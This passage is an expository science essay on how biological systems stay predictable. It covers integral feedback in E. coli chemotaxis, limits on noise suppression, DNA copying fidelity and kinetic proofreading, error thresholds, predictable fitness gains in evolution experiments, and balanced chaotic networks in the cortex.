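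## A swimming bacterium: variables held steady by feedback

Living things keep many quantities nearly constant while their surroundings change and the molecules inside them collide and react at random. Biologists call this homeostasis. Human examples include body temperature and blood calcium. One of the best-studied examples is the rate at which the bacterium *Escherichia coli* changes direction as it swims.

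*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random direction. The tumbles come at random moments, so nobody can forecast a cell's path for more than a few runs, but the average tumbling rate is much more predictable. If someone mixes an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, evenly into the water, the rate drops almost to zero. Over the next several minutes it climbs back to its former level, although the attractant is still there. Biologists call this exact adaptation. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online textbook, the steady tumbling rate is the same across a more than 100,000-fold range of attractant concentrations.

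Adaptation helps the cell find food. A bacterium is too small to compare the attractant concentrations at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time as it swims. It tumbles less when the concentration is rising, so its runs towards the attractant are longer than its runs away. Without adaptation, a high background concentration would suppress tumbling permanently, and the cell could not respond to a further rise.

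### Why the rate returns exactly

The cell's receptors switch between an active and an inactive form. Active receptors cause tumbling through a messenger protein, CheY. Attractant makes the receptors less likely to be active. The enzyme CheR slowly attaches methyl groups, small chemical tags, to the receptors, which makes them more likely to be active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. When attractant arrives, the receptors gain tags until their activity recovers.

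It is harder to explain why the recovery is exact. Earlier models had to assume precisely chosen reaction rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, avoided this with two assumptions. CheR works at full capacity, so it adds tags at a constant rate V_R. CheB removes tags only from active receptors, so its rate depends only on the total activity A. The number M of tagged receptors then follows

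dM/dt = V_R − V_B A/(K + A),

where V_B is CheB's maximum rate and K is the activity at which it works at half that rate. The number stops changing only when

A = K V_R/(V_B − V_R).

The attractant concentration doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity has to return to the same value at every concentration.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised this as a standard engineering method. Let y be the variable to regulate, y* its target and x the internal state of the controller. In integral feedback,

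dx/dt = k(y − y*),

where k is a constant. In a steady state x doesn't change, so y must equal y*, whatever the disturbance and whatever the other constants in the system. The name comes from the fact that x adds up, or integrates, all the past errors. (In the bacterium the sign is reversed, because the receptors gain tags when their activity is too low.)

Suppose that y = d − gx, where d is an outside disturbance and g is the strength of the controller's effect. If d jumps and then stays constant, the error y − y* decays to zero in proportion to e^(−gkt). A controller that responded only to the present error, with x = k(y − y*), would leave a permanent error of (d − y*)/(1 + gk). With gk = 9, it would remove only 90% of the disturbance.

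An initial error in a conserved quantity stays the same size, whereas feedback shrinks an initial error in the variable it controls, y. A forecaster who knows the target value can therefore predict y without measuring it, as long as the controller works.

Yi and colleagues also argue that adaptation requires some form of integral feedback if it is to stay exact when the constants vary. They suggest that integral feedback may underlie many other cases of homeostasis, and blood calcium is a likely example. When calcium falls, the body releases more parathyroid hormone, which makes the kidneys produce the active form of vitamin D faster. Active vitamin D therefore builds up for as long as calcium stays low, and it increases the uptake of calcium from food.

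### Changing the protein levels

Barkai and Leibler tested their idea in a more detailed computer model by randomly changing the reaction rates and protein levels. When they changed every constant by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered models still came within about 15% of exact adaptation. The adaptation time varied much more.

In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, did the corresponding experiment on living bacteria. They engineered cells to make more or less of particular proteins, added a large dose of aspartate and counted tumbles on video. They defined the precision of adaptation as the tumbling rate of untreated cells divided by the rate of treated cells after recovery, so a precision of 1 means that adaptation is exact. They defined the adaptation time as the time the tumbling rate took to climb halfway back.

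They varied CheR the most, from about 0.4 to 50 times its normal level. Between 0.4 and 6 times the normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute and the steady tumbling rate roughly tripled. The precision stayed at 1 to within experimental error. Cells without any CheR did not tumble and could not adapt to attractant. Changes to other proteins gave similar results:

| Change | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
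|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ, a protein that switches off CheY | 1.6 | 10 | 1.10 ± 0.14 |
| Six of the system's proteins at 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

The steady tumbling rate varies more than elevenfold in this table, while the precision never differs from 1 by more than the measurement error. But that error is large enough that the experiment could have missed a modest dependence on CheR. In the CheR data that Biocircuits replots, individual measurements of precision range from 0.82 to 1.16.

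Alon's group also tested where the feedback comes from. Active receptors switch on an enzyme that attaches phosphate to CheB and makes it work faster, and many biologists had thought this loop caused exact adaptation. The group replaced CheB with a version that lacks the part where the phosphate attaches, and the cells still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. This result is strong evidence against the phosphate loop as the explanation, and it fits Barkai and Leibler's assumption that CheB acts only on active receptors. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) still attributes the integral feedback to the phosphate loop.

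According to the formula for A, the steady activity depends on the enzyme levels. If V_R is a third of V_B, the steady activity is K/2. If the cell then makes 50% more CheR, V_R rises to half of V_B and the steady activity doubles to K. Cells contain few CheR molecules (Barkai and Leibler consider 100 to 300 in their model), so chance differences in their number can be large. Genetically identical bacteria differ widely in tumbling rate and adaptation time. Keegstra and colleagues (2017) note that such differences persist for a cell's whole generation, because most proteins last longer than the cell cycle. A forecaster who has never observed a particular cell therefore can't say exactly how often it will tumble, but can predict that its tumbling rate will return to its previous value.

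### Where the record of the disturbance goes

Once the tumbling rate has recovered, it no longer shows whether anyone added attractant, but the tags on the receptors do. In the example above, where y = d − gx, the controller's state settles at x = (d − y*)/g, so someone who measured x could calculate the disturbance. The controller can cancel a disturbance only by changing its own state to match, so x records the disturbance more accurately when the controller removes it more completely from y.

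In the bacterium this record is approximately logarithmic. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* describes a model in which, for attractant concentrations u well inside the range from about 18 micromolar to 3 millimolar, the receptors' activity depends only on ue^(−γm), where m is the methylation level and γ is a constant. To keep the activity at its target, m must equal (ln u)/γ plus a constant. Each doubling of the concentration therefore adds the same number of methyl tags and produces the same temporary drop in tumbling, whatever the starting concentration.

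The tumbling rate is therefore not a closed variable. Two cells in different concentrations can tumble equally often, but if someone moves both into clean water, the one from the higher concentration will respond more strongly. Predicting the response also requires knowing the methylation level.

The guarantee that y returns to y* also requires a constant input, as *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) emphasises, but a swimming cell keeps changing its own input. If the disturbance d in the example rises steadily at a rate c, the error settles at c/(gk) instead of zero. So while a cell swims up a gradient, its tumbling rate stays below the target, and this lasting error carries it towards the attractant. In Barkai and Leibler's model, a change of about 1% per second in the share of receptors that hold attractant is enough to make cells drift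 at about a micrometre per second. The regulated variable therefore reflects how fast the disturbance is changing now, but carries little information about its past level.

### The cost of suppressing random fluctuations

Integral feedback holds the average of a variable at an exact value, but the variable can still fluctuate around it. In antithetic feedback, which researchers have built into living cells, a cell makes one controller molecule, Z₁, at a constant rate μ and another, Z₂, at a rate θy, where y is the number of copies of the regulated molecule. Z₁ raises the production of the regulated molecule. When a Z₁ and a Z₂ meet, they destroy each other, which leaves the difference between their numbers unchanged. Only production affects this difference, so it changes at the rate μ − θy. It therefore integrates the error in y, which keeps the average of y at exactly μ/θ.

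*Information-theoretic bounds and costs of antithetic control* (Tkačik, Gagrani and Khammash, 2026) simulated 2,048 versions with different reaction rates and targets. The average stayed on target, but the fluctuations were larger than they would be without feedback. The variance of y would be 1.5 times its average without feedback, but it was between 1.9 and 3.4 times the average in the middle 90% of the versions that did not oscillate. For a target of 100 molecules, this is a standard deviation of 14 to 18 molecules instead of 12. The controller adds noise of its own because it consists of a limited number of molecules that react at random.

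Better designs can reduce the noise, but only up to a limit, which Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) derived in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*. They consider molecules that a cell makes at random moments and that decay at random. Let F be the variance of their number divided by its average, which is 1 without any control. The cell senses the number by making signal molecules at a rate proportional to it, and r is the number of signals it makes for each controlled molecule. Lestas and colleagues then assume the best controller imaginable, which has a record of every past signal and adjusts production perfectly. Its only handicap is that signals appear at random, like photons from a faint lamp. Counting for longer doesn't solve this problem, because the number of controlled molecules changes in the meantime. The resulting limit is equivalent to

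F ≥ 1/(1 + rF).

The term rF reflects how much information the signals carry, and it shrinks along with F because signals carry less information about a number that hardly varies. When r is large, F can't fall much below 1/√r. The standard deviation is proportional to √F, so at best it falls with the fourth root of r. One signal per molecule can reduce the standard deviation by at most 21%. Reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 signals per molecule, whereas averaging over independent molecules, as in a gas, needs only a hundred times as many molecules for a tenfold reduction.

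Relaying the signal through several steps takes more signalling events, because every step loses information. A chain of five steps needs at least 25 times as many events in total as a single step. Lestas and colleagues give the example of plasmids, small rings of DNA that a bacterium can lose when it divides if it has too few copies. Most plasmids transcribe their control genes tens of thousands of times per cell cycle, but many other processes in cells remain noisy.

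The 2010 limit applies to control through the rate of production. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to controllers that change how fast molecules decay, and again finds that the capacity of the signalling channel limits how far the noise can fall. *Coupled Reaction Networks for Noise Suppression* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the 2010 limit assumes separate reactions for the controlled molecules and the controller, so a single reaction that changes both may offer a way around it.

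Feedback also has to leave the cell able to respond to real changes. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, compare the variance σ², the response time T and the sensitivity κ to an outside signal with their values σ₀², T₀ and κ₀ without feedback. For small fluctuations around a single steady state, they find that

(σ²/σ₀²)(T/T₀)/(κ/κ₀)² > 1/2.

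If sensitivity and speed stay the same, feedback can at best halve the variance. Cutting the variance to a tenth without losing sensitivity makes the response at least five times slower. Kong and Liu derived the inequality behind these limits for systems with two variables, and their simulations support it for systems with ten.

### How regulation fails

Adaptation in *E. coli* is approximate and works only within a certain range. The controller reaches its limit when the receptors run out of sites for methyl groups. In the model of *Dynamics of chemo-receptor activity with time-periodic attractant field* (2025), each pair of receptor molecules can carry at most eight methyl groups. Once the sites are full, x can't rise any further, and additional attractant changes y permanently. Precision declines well before that point. In *Precision and Kinetics of Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis*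 (2010), Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues measured a loss of precision at attractant concentrations as low as about 10 micromolar.

The controller's record can also fade. If x is the concentration of a molecule that decays at a rate λ, then dx/dt = k(y − y*) − λx, and the steady state has an error of λx/k instead of zero. Even a stable molecule becomes more dilute as a cell grows. *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* (2026) describes this as a major difficulty in building integral controllers from molecules. Engineers therefore often settle for "quasi-integral" control, in which the controller's reactions are fast enough relative to the decay to keep the error small. Most of the feedback circuits built so far are in bacteria, but they are beginning to appear in mammalian cells.

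Feedback can amplify an error if it acts on old information. Suppose a controller reduces the error at a rate a times the error it measured a time τ ago. If aτ is greater than π/2, the controller keeps pushing after the error has changed sign, and the variable oscillates more and more widely until something else limits it. For example, a controller that would shrink an error by a factor of e in one minute without delay causes growing oscillations if its information is more than about 1.6 minutes old. Strong feedback therefore needs fast signals. Lestas and colleagues warn that the feedback strength which best suppresses noise in plasmids may be so high that any delay would destabilise the system. Some of the antithetic controllers that Tkačik and colleagues simulated also oscillate, although their equations contain no explicit delay, because the chain of reactions between the controller and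 the regulated molecule has the same effect.

Finally, the target can move even when the controller works perfectly. During a fever, the brain raises its target for body temperature. A person at 38 °C whose target has risen to 39 °C shivers and feels cold because 38 °C is now too low. A forecaster who had recorded 37 °C every day for a year would predict the wrong temperature without knowing about the infection. Barkai and Leibler note that a bacterium can also change its target, its steady activity, over long periods by making more or less of the enzymes that add and remove tags, while still adapting exactly over shorter periods.

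## A copied genome: information kept by error correction

*E. coli* also has to preserve its genome, a DNA sequence of about 4.6 million letters, each one of four bases (A, C, G or T). Cells do this by error correction. No conservation law protects the order of the letters, since a sequence with a different letter at some position is just as possible chemically. Feedback like that in the tumbling system wouldn't help either, because it needs a fixed target, and a cell has to keep whichever sequence it inherited.

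### Why a majority vote works

Suppose noise flips a stored bit with probability p = 1% at every step. After n steps the bit is correct if it has flipped an even number of times, which has probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^n)/2. After 100 steps this is about 57%, little better than a guess.

With three copies that are all reset to the majority value after every step, the vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same step, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0003. After 100 steps the stored value is right about 97% of the time. The repeated checking is essential, because if the three copies were compared only at the end of the 100 steps, the majority would be right just 60% of the time.

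With five copies, the error per step falls to about 0.00001, and each additional pair reduces it about thirtyfold. Adding molecules improves averaging and feedback much more slowly. A bit has only two possible values, so a successful correction restores it exactly and small errors don't build up.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all the copies flip together in one step out of a thousand, no number of copies can bring the error per step below 0.001. Once most of the copies are wrong, later votes preserve the error. After 10,000 steps even the tripled bit is no better than a guess. Redundancy delays the loss of information but doesn't prevent it. This matters for whether error correction is an exception to Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, a result about which information survives a long chain of steps.

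Engineers use the same principle. In 1956 John von Neumann showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts by sending each signal along a bundle of wires and repeatedly restoring the majority value. The restoring parts can fail too, so the method works only if their failure rate is below a threshold. Computer memory uses less redundancy. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, each recording whether a particular group of bits contains an odd number of ones. The pattern of failed checks identifies any single flipped bit, and the memory flips it back.

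### Three stages of copying

DNA has two strands, with A always opposite T and C opposite G, so each strand determines the other. To copy its genome, a cell separates the strands and builds a new partner for each. It keeps errors rare in three stages.

The first stage is base selection. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds the new strand, has a pocket that fits only a correct pair, and a wrong letter slows the reaction down. Polymerases still make about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 letters (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018, *Fidelity of DNA replication*). Proofreading, the second stage, makes errors 100 to 1,000 times rarer. After a mismatch, the end of the new strand peels away from the old one and moves to a second site, 3 to 4 nanometres away in one well-studied virus polymerase, where the enzyme cuts off the last letter.

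The third stage, mismatch repair, finds mismatched pairs after the polymerase has moved on. A mismatch shows that there is an error but not which strand contains it. *E. coli* tells the strands apart by the methyl groups it attaches to DNA wherever the letters GATC occur. It attaches them only a few minutes after copying, so the new strand is briefly unmarked. The repair proteins cut the unmarked strand and remove the stretch containing the error, and the cell rebuilds that stretch by copying the old strand.

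Researchers can measure what each stage contributes by disabling the others. Jago, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli*, pooled 32 experiments in which bacteria accumulated mutations over thousands of generations with little interference from natural selection. The mutation rate was about 120 times normal without mismatch repair and about 4,000 times normal without proofreading. Disabling mismatch repair as well as proofreading raises the rate another 1.5-fold, as Niccum (2018) reports in *The Spectrum of Replication Errors in the Absence of Error Correction*. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives the normal rate as 2.2 × 10^-10 per letter per generation. Together these figures imply roughly the following error rates:

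| Stages at work | Errors per letter | Errors per genome copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base selection only | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 6 |
| Base selection and proofreading | 2.6 × 10^-8 | 0.12 |
| All three | 2.2 × 10^-10 | 0.001 |

Proofreading reduces errors about 50-fold, and mismatch repair reduces them another 120-fold. Losing proofreading alone raises the error rate far more than 50-fold because the extra errors overwhelm mismatch repair, which then removes only about a third of them.

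With all three stages, a gene of 1,000 letters mutates on average once in 4.5 million generations, whereas with base selection alone it would mutate about once in 800. The true interval with all three stages may be longer. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* gives a lower mutation rate, 8.9 × 10^-11 per letter, at which the gene would mutate about once in 11 million generations.

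Mismatch repair fails to correct about 1% of the errors that reach it. In *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate reveals the origin and dynamics*, Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024) attached a fluorescent label to a repair protein that gathers at mismatches, and followed more than 20,000 errors in living *E. coli*. Most of the bright spots disappeared after about 40 seconds, when the cell had removed the error. The spots at unrepaired errors lasted longer than 14 minutes, typically until the next round of copying made the error permanent. These lasting spots appeared about as often as mutations do, so many mutations must come from errors that the cell detected but failed to repair. The repairs probably failed because the new strand received its methyl marks too early. More repairs failed when the researchers gave cells an extra copy of the gene for the marking enzyme.

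The remaining errors are spread unevenly over the genome. Jago and colleagues found that the letters around a site affect its mutation rate, sometimes from hundreds of letters away. A forecaster can therefore say which sites are more likely to mutate, but not which one will mutate next.

### Checking the same difference twice

An enzyme distinguishes right from wrong molecules largely by how firmly they bind. If the wrong molecule's binding is weaker by a free energy ΔG, a single binding step lets through at least a fraction

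f₀ = e^(−ΔG/RT)

of errors, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. Adding more steps doesn't help if they are all close to equilibrium, because molecules then pass through them in both directions and the final proportions still depend only on ΔG.

John Hopfield proposed a way around this limit in *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974). After the first binding step, a practically irreversible reaction that consumes energy moves the molecule into a second state. From there it either becomes part of the product or falls off, and a wrong molecule is again more likely to fall off. Because a molecule can hardly reach the second state without passing through the first, the error fractions of the two steps multiply, and the overall error fraction can fall to f₀². A difference in binding that lets through one error in 100 can thus give one in 10,000. In DNA copying, the irreversible step is adding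 a letter to the strand, and cutting it off again is the second chance to remove an error.

Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, tested the idea on an enzyme used in making proteins. The enzyme attaches the amino acid isoleucine to a carrier molecule but sometimes attaches valine, which is almost the same shape. It used 1.5 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per finished product with isoleucine and 270 per finished product with valine. With only one check, it would have used one in either case. The second check therefore rejected a third of the correct molecules and all but one in 270 of the wrong ones, a 180-fold improvement. Since the first check favoured isoleucine by a factor of 100, the combined error rate was about one in 18,000.

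The mechanism also works without such an elaborate enzyme. *Experimental demonstration of kinetic proofreading inherited in ligation-based information replication* (2025) shows it in a system that copies information by joining short strands along a template, where the joining is the irreversible step. Greater accuracy usually takes more time and energy, but *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) calculates that real proofreading systems have evolved close to the best achievable combination of speed, accuracy and energy use.

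### The error threshold

Even at one mutation per thousand genome copies, a lineage would collect about a thousand mutations in a million generations. Over such long periods, preserving the genome also requires natural selection, which removes cells with harmful mutations and leaves less damaged copies to reproduce. In 1971 Manfred Eigen showed that selection can't preserve a sequence if the error rate is too high.

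Suppose that a sequence of L letters makes its carriers reproduce s times as fast as the rest of the population, and that each letter has a probability μ of being miscopied. A share (1 − μ)^L of the offspring inherit the sequence without errors, so it persists only if s(1 − μ)^L is greater than 1. For small μ, this means

L < (ln s)/μ.

With s = 2 and μ = 1/1,000, the limit is about 690 letters. If the sequence has 1,000 letters, 37% of the offspring inherit it intact, so its carriers produce 0.74 intact copies for every copy the rest of the population makes of itself. The sequence disappears even though it is the best one available. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the limit for copying without proofreading at about 100 to 1,000 letters. This is a problem for theories of the origin of life, because accurate copying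 requires proteins, and the genes for those proteins are too long to survive inaccurate copying. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox.

Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily kill the population. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) gives an example with two genotypes. The faster one has three offspring per parent and loses a fraction 2μ of them to mutation, while the slower one has two and loses a fraction μ. When μ is 25%, both produce 1.5 unmutated offspring per parent. Above that threshold, the slower but more robust genotype replaces the faster one, yet the population keeps growing until μ reaches 50%. The faster genotype also becomes rare gradually as μ approaches the threshold, so the change is less sudden than its usual name, "error catastrophe", suggests.

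The threshold also depends on how many mutations do harm. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that most calculations assume a single best sequence and that all others are worse but can still reproduce. *E. coli* without proofreading or mismatch repair makes about six errors per genome copy, so only about one copy in 400 is perfect. By the simple formula, the original genome would need a 400-fold advantage to persist, but these bacteria can survive because most errors do little harm. Selection preserves what the genes do more reliably than their exact sequence. This tolerance has limits, though. Yeast that lacks both mismatch repair and the proofreading of one of its main polymerases dies out unless a further mutation rescues it. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* studies cells that escaped in this way.

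Viruses provide evidence for a limit on genome length. Most viruses with genomes of RNA, a close relative of DNA, do not proofread, and in most families the genome is shorter than 15,000 letters. Coronaviruses do proofread, and they and their relatives have the longest known RNA genomes. Drugs that raise the mutation rate also weaken RNA viruses, although Bull and colleagues argue that these drugs work by driving the population extinct, not by pushing it over an error threshold.

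A virus from a sea sponge in Sydney Harbour doesn't fit this pattern. *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism* (Petrone, Grove and colleagues, 2024) reports that its genome has almost 40,000 letters but no recognisable proofreading gene. The team searched for genes that resemble known ones in sequence or predicted protein shape, so the virus may still correct errors in an unfamiliar way. It may also have an unusually accurate polymerase or tolerate more mutations than other viruses.

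### Similar fitness from different mutations

Errors that escape correction supply the variation for evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in six or seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor.

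Lenski reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. The way fitness changes over time is also predictable. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested a power law, w = (1 + bt)^a, where w is fitness, t is time, and a and b are constants estimated from the first 50,000 generations. Under this law, fitness rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. The power law described fitness over the next 10,000 generations better than a curve with an upper limit.

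The mutations behind these similar curves were much less alike. Genome sequencing has shown that different populations often had mutations in the same genes, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. Six of the twelve populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. This can happen because the genes for error correction are themselves part of the genome, so a mutation can disable them. The higher rates slightly sped up adaptation, but several of these populations later evolved lower rates, probably because most mutations with any effect are harmful.

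After about 31,000 generations, one population, unlike the others, evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Nothing in the smooth fitness curve indicated that this would happen. Citrate had been in the medium from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after about 20,000 generations, so it must have depended on earlier mutations. *Evolution retraces its steps to advance* (Kliebenstein, 2015) describes two mutations with opposite effects that contributed to the new trait.

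### Why fitness is easier to forecast

In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (2014), Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of a population's fitness on adaptation from that of its particular mutations. They let hundreds of yeast lines diverge from one ancestor for 250 generations and chose 64 founders with a range of fitnesses. They started ten populations from each founder, and these evolved for another 500 generations and became 6.6% fitter on average.

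Populations descended from less fit founders adapted faster, so differences in fitness shrank over time, whereas in a chaotic system small differences grow. The founder's fitness explained 46% of the variation in the populations' fitness gains, and its specific mutations explained only another 4%. Chance during evolution accounted for 29% and measurement error for the remaining 21%. Fitness was thus close to a closed variable. A founder's fitness predicted its descendants' average gain almost as well as its fitness and mutations together, though the gain of any single population remained uncertain.

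The sequences were far less predictable. Of 1,150 new mutations in about a hundred sequenced clones, all but four were unique at the level of single letters. Twenty-four genes mutated in at least three populations, whereas chance would produce about four such genes. But clones from the same founder were no more likely to share mutated genes than clones from different founders.

The researchers considered three explanations for the slowdown. Fitter founders might have had fewer useful mutations left, but their descendants acquired just as many mutations. Each founder might have had its own set of useful mutations, but then clones from the same founder should have shared more of them than they did. The researchers tested the third explanation, that the same mutation helps less in a fitter cell, by deleting three genes, one at a time, from founders of different fitness. Each deletion helped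 less in fitter founders, and hardly at all in those about 8% fitter than the original ancestor.

Later work supports this pattern. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, followed more than 18,000 yeast populations and found that initial fitness predicted adaptation almost perfectly. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, show that diminishing returns can arise without any special mechanism when many genes affect a trait and interact widely. According to *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis* (2024), the rate at which a mutation's benefit falls as fitness rises is nearly the same across environments, though this may not hold for drastic changes such as exposure to drugs.

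In *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, Udekwu and Marx (2026) describe new results from yeast and report that an evolved strain's growth in other environments is fairly predictable, because the selected mutations affected only a few underlying traits. Fitness in one environment is not enough by itself to predict growth in another.

Sequences can also be predictable if few mutations solve the problem a population faces. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that starving populations repeatedly evolved the same changes. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, so many different mutations raised fitness that knowing how fast a population would adapt was little help in predicting which genes would change.

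## The cerebral cortex: chaotic spikes and stable population activity

The yeast populations became fitter at a predictable rate through unpredictable mutations. Activity in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, can also be more predictable overall than in its individual parts. A practised movement can involve nearly the same overall pattern of activity for years, even though the signals of individual cells differ each time.

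Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron fires a spike when the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and pushes those neurons' voltages up if the firing neuron is excitatory or down if it is inhibitory. When a neuron is close to its threshold, a tiny change in voltage can add or remove a whole spike.

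### One extra spike

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated the effect of a single extra spike by recording from neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in a neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If a neuron has 1,500 targets, an average chance of about 2% per target would produce this many. The team also found that a single spike detectably raises the firing rate of the local network.

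If each of the 28 extra spikes caused 28 more, there would be 784 at the next stage and about 22,000 at the one after. Activity doesn't grow like this because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which suppress other spikes. But each suppressed spike is also a change, so the detailed pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts whatever the stimulus, and that these fluctuations carry no information.

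Such noise shifts when a neuron crosses its threshold. A message that depended on exact spike timing would therefore be unreliable, unless the neurons received inputs large and fast enough to overwhelm the noise. Some theories propose such inputs, for example from groups of neurons that fire together and set off the next group, but they were very rare in the recordings. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes carries the message. Rates remain reliable despite the noise because they average over many neurons. A thousand independent neurons that each fire five times a second produce about 250 spikes in 50 milliseconds, give or take 16, whereas a single neuron usually produces none.

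Other experiments in the same part of the cortex have found precise spike timing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice actively touching an object with their whiskers (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*). More than 70% of the spikes came within brief, millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. (A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch can't fire a fraction of a spike, so the variance is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.3 for spikes at random times.) *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* cites a study in which the time of the first spike improved the decoding of whisker stimuli by 44% over spike counts.

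Both findings can be true because a touch probably drives many cells at almost the same moment, and London and colleagues allowed an exception for such large, fast events. Their argument is stronger for activity that is not timed by a sudden outside event. *Temporal response patterns of Layer 4 rat barrel cortex neurons* still describes spike count versus spike timing as an open debate.

### How a chaotic network keeps a steady rate

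A rate code works only if the average rate stays stable in a network that amplifies single spikes. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky had already shown how this could happen in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996). Each neuron in their model is active when its total input exceeds a threshold and inactive otherwise. It receives input from about K randomly chosen neurons in each of the excitatory and inhibitory populations, where K is much smaller than the number of neurons in the network. The strength of each connection is proportional to 1/√K.

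The total excitation is then proportional to K × 1/√K = √K. If K is 1,000, this is about 30 times the scale of the threshold, so excitation alone would keep every neuron firing constantly. Inhibition nearly cancels this excitation. The number of active inputs fluctuates at random by about √K, which changes the total input by about √K × 1/√K = 1, roughly the scale of the threshold. Neurons therefore fire when a fluctuation carries them over the threshold, so their firing is irregular even if the external input is constant.

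The cancellation also determines the average rates. Let r_E and r_I be the rates of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons and r₀ the rate of the outside input. For the large terms to cancel in both groups,

r_E − J_E r_I + a_E r₀ = 0

r_E − J_I r_I + a_I r₀ = 0,

where J_E and J_I are the strengths of inhibition on the two groups, and a_E and a_I are the strengths of the outside input, all relative to the excitation within the network. For example, if J_E = 2, J_I = 1.8, a_E = 1 and a_I = 0.8, both rates equal r₀. The equations don't mention the state of any particular neuron, and they are linear, so doubling the input doubles both rates even though each neuron is all-or-nothing.

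The balance between excitation and inhibition works as feedback. If the outside input suddenly rises by 1%, the factor √K multiplies the increase, leaving an uncancelled excess of about 30% of the threshold scale. Firing rates then change quickly until inhibition cancels the excess, and the network responds much faster than a single neuron can.

In a longer analysis, *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found that the detailed state is extremely sensitive to small changes in the starting state. They also found that correlations between cells are weak and vanish as the network grows. As in the gas, a steady average depends on the correlations being weak.

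Networks of more realistic model neurons can be chaotic too. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found "extensive" chaos, in which the number of independent directions in which errors grow is proportional to the size of the network. This chaos occurred even in purely inhibitory networks driven from outside, and adding excitatory neurons intensified it. Earlier studies of inhibitory networks, using a different model neuron, had found "stable chaos", in which the firing looks irregular but small errors die out. *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) reports that balanced activity has the same statistics whether or not the network contains excitatory connections of its own. Irregular firing therefore doesn't prove chaos, and the balance can control the rates whether or not the network is chaotic.

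### Stable patterns in changing sets of neurons

Different movements require different patterns of cortical activity, so an animal's cortex has to do more than keep an average rate steady. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) examined whether these patterns last. They trained six monkeys to move a handle from a central position to one of several targets, usually eight, and recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in three areas of the cortex. The recordings from each monkey spanned between three weeks and two years, during which the electrodes gradually picked up different neurons.

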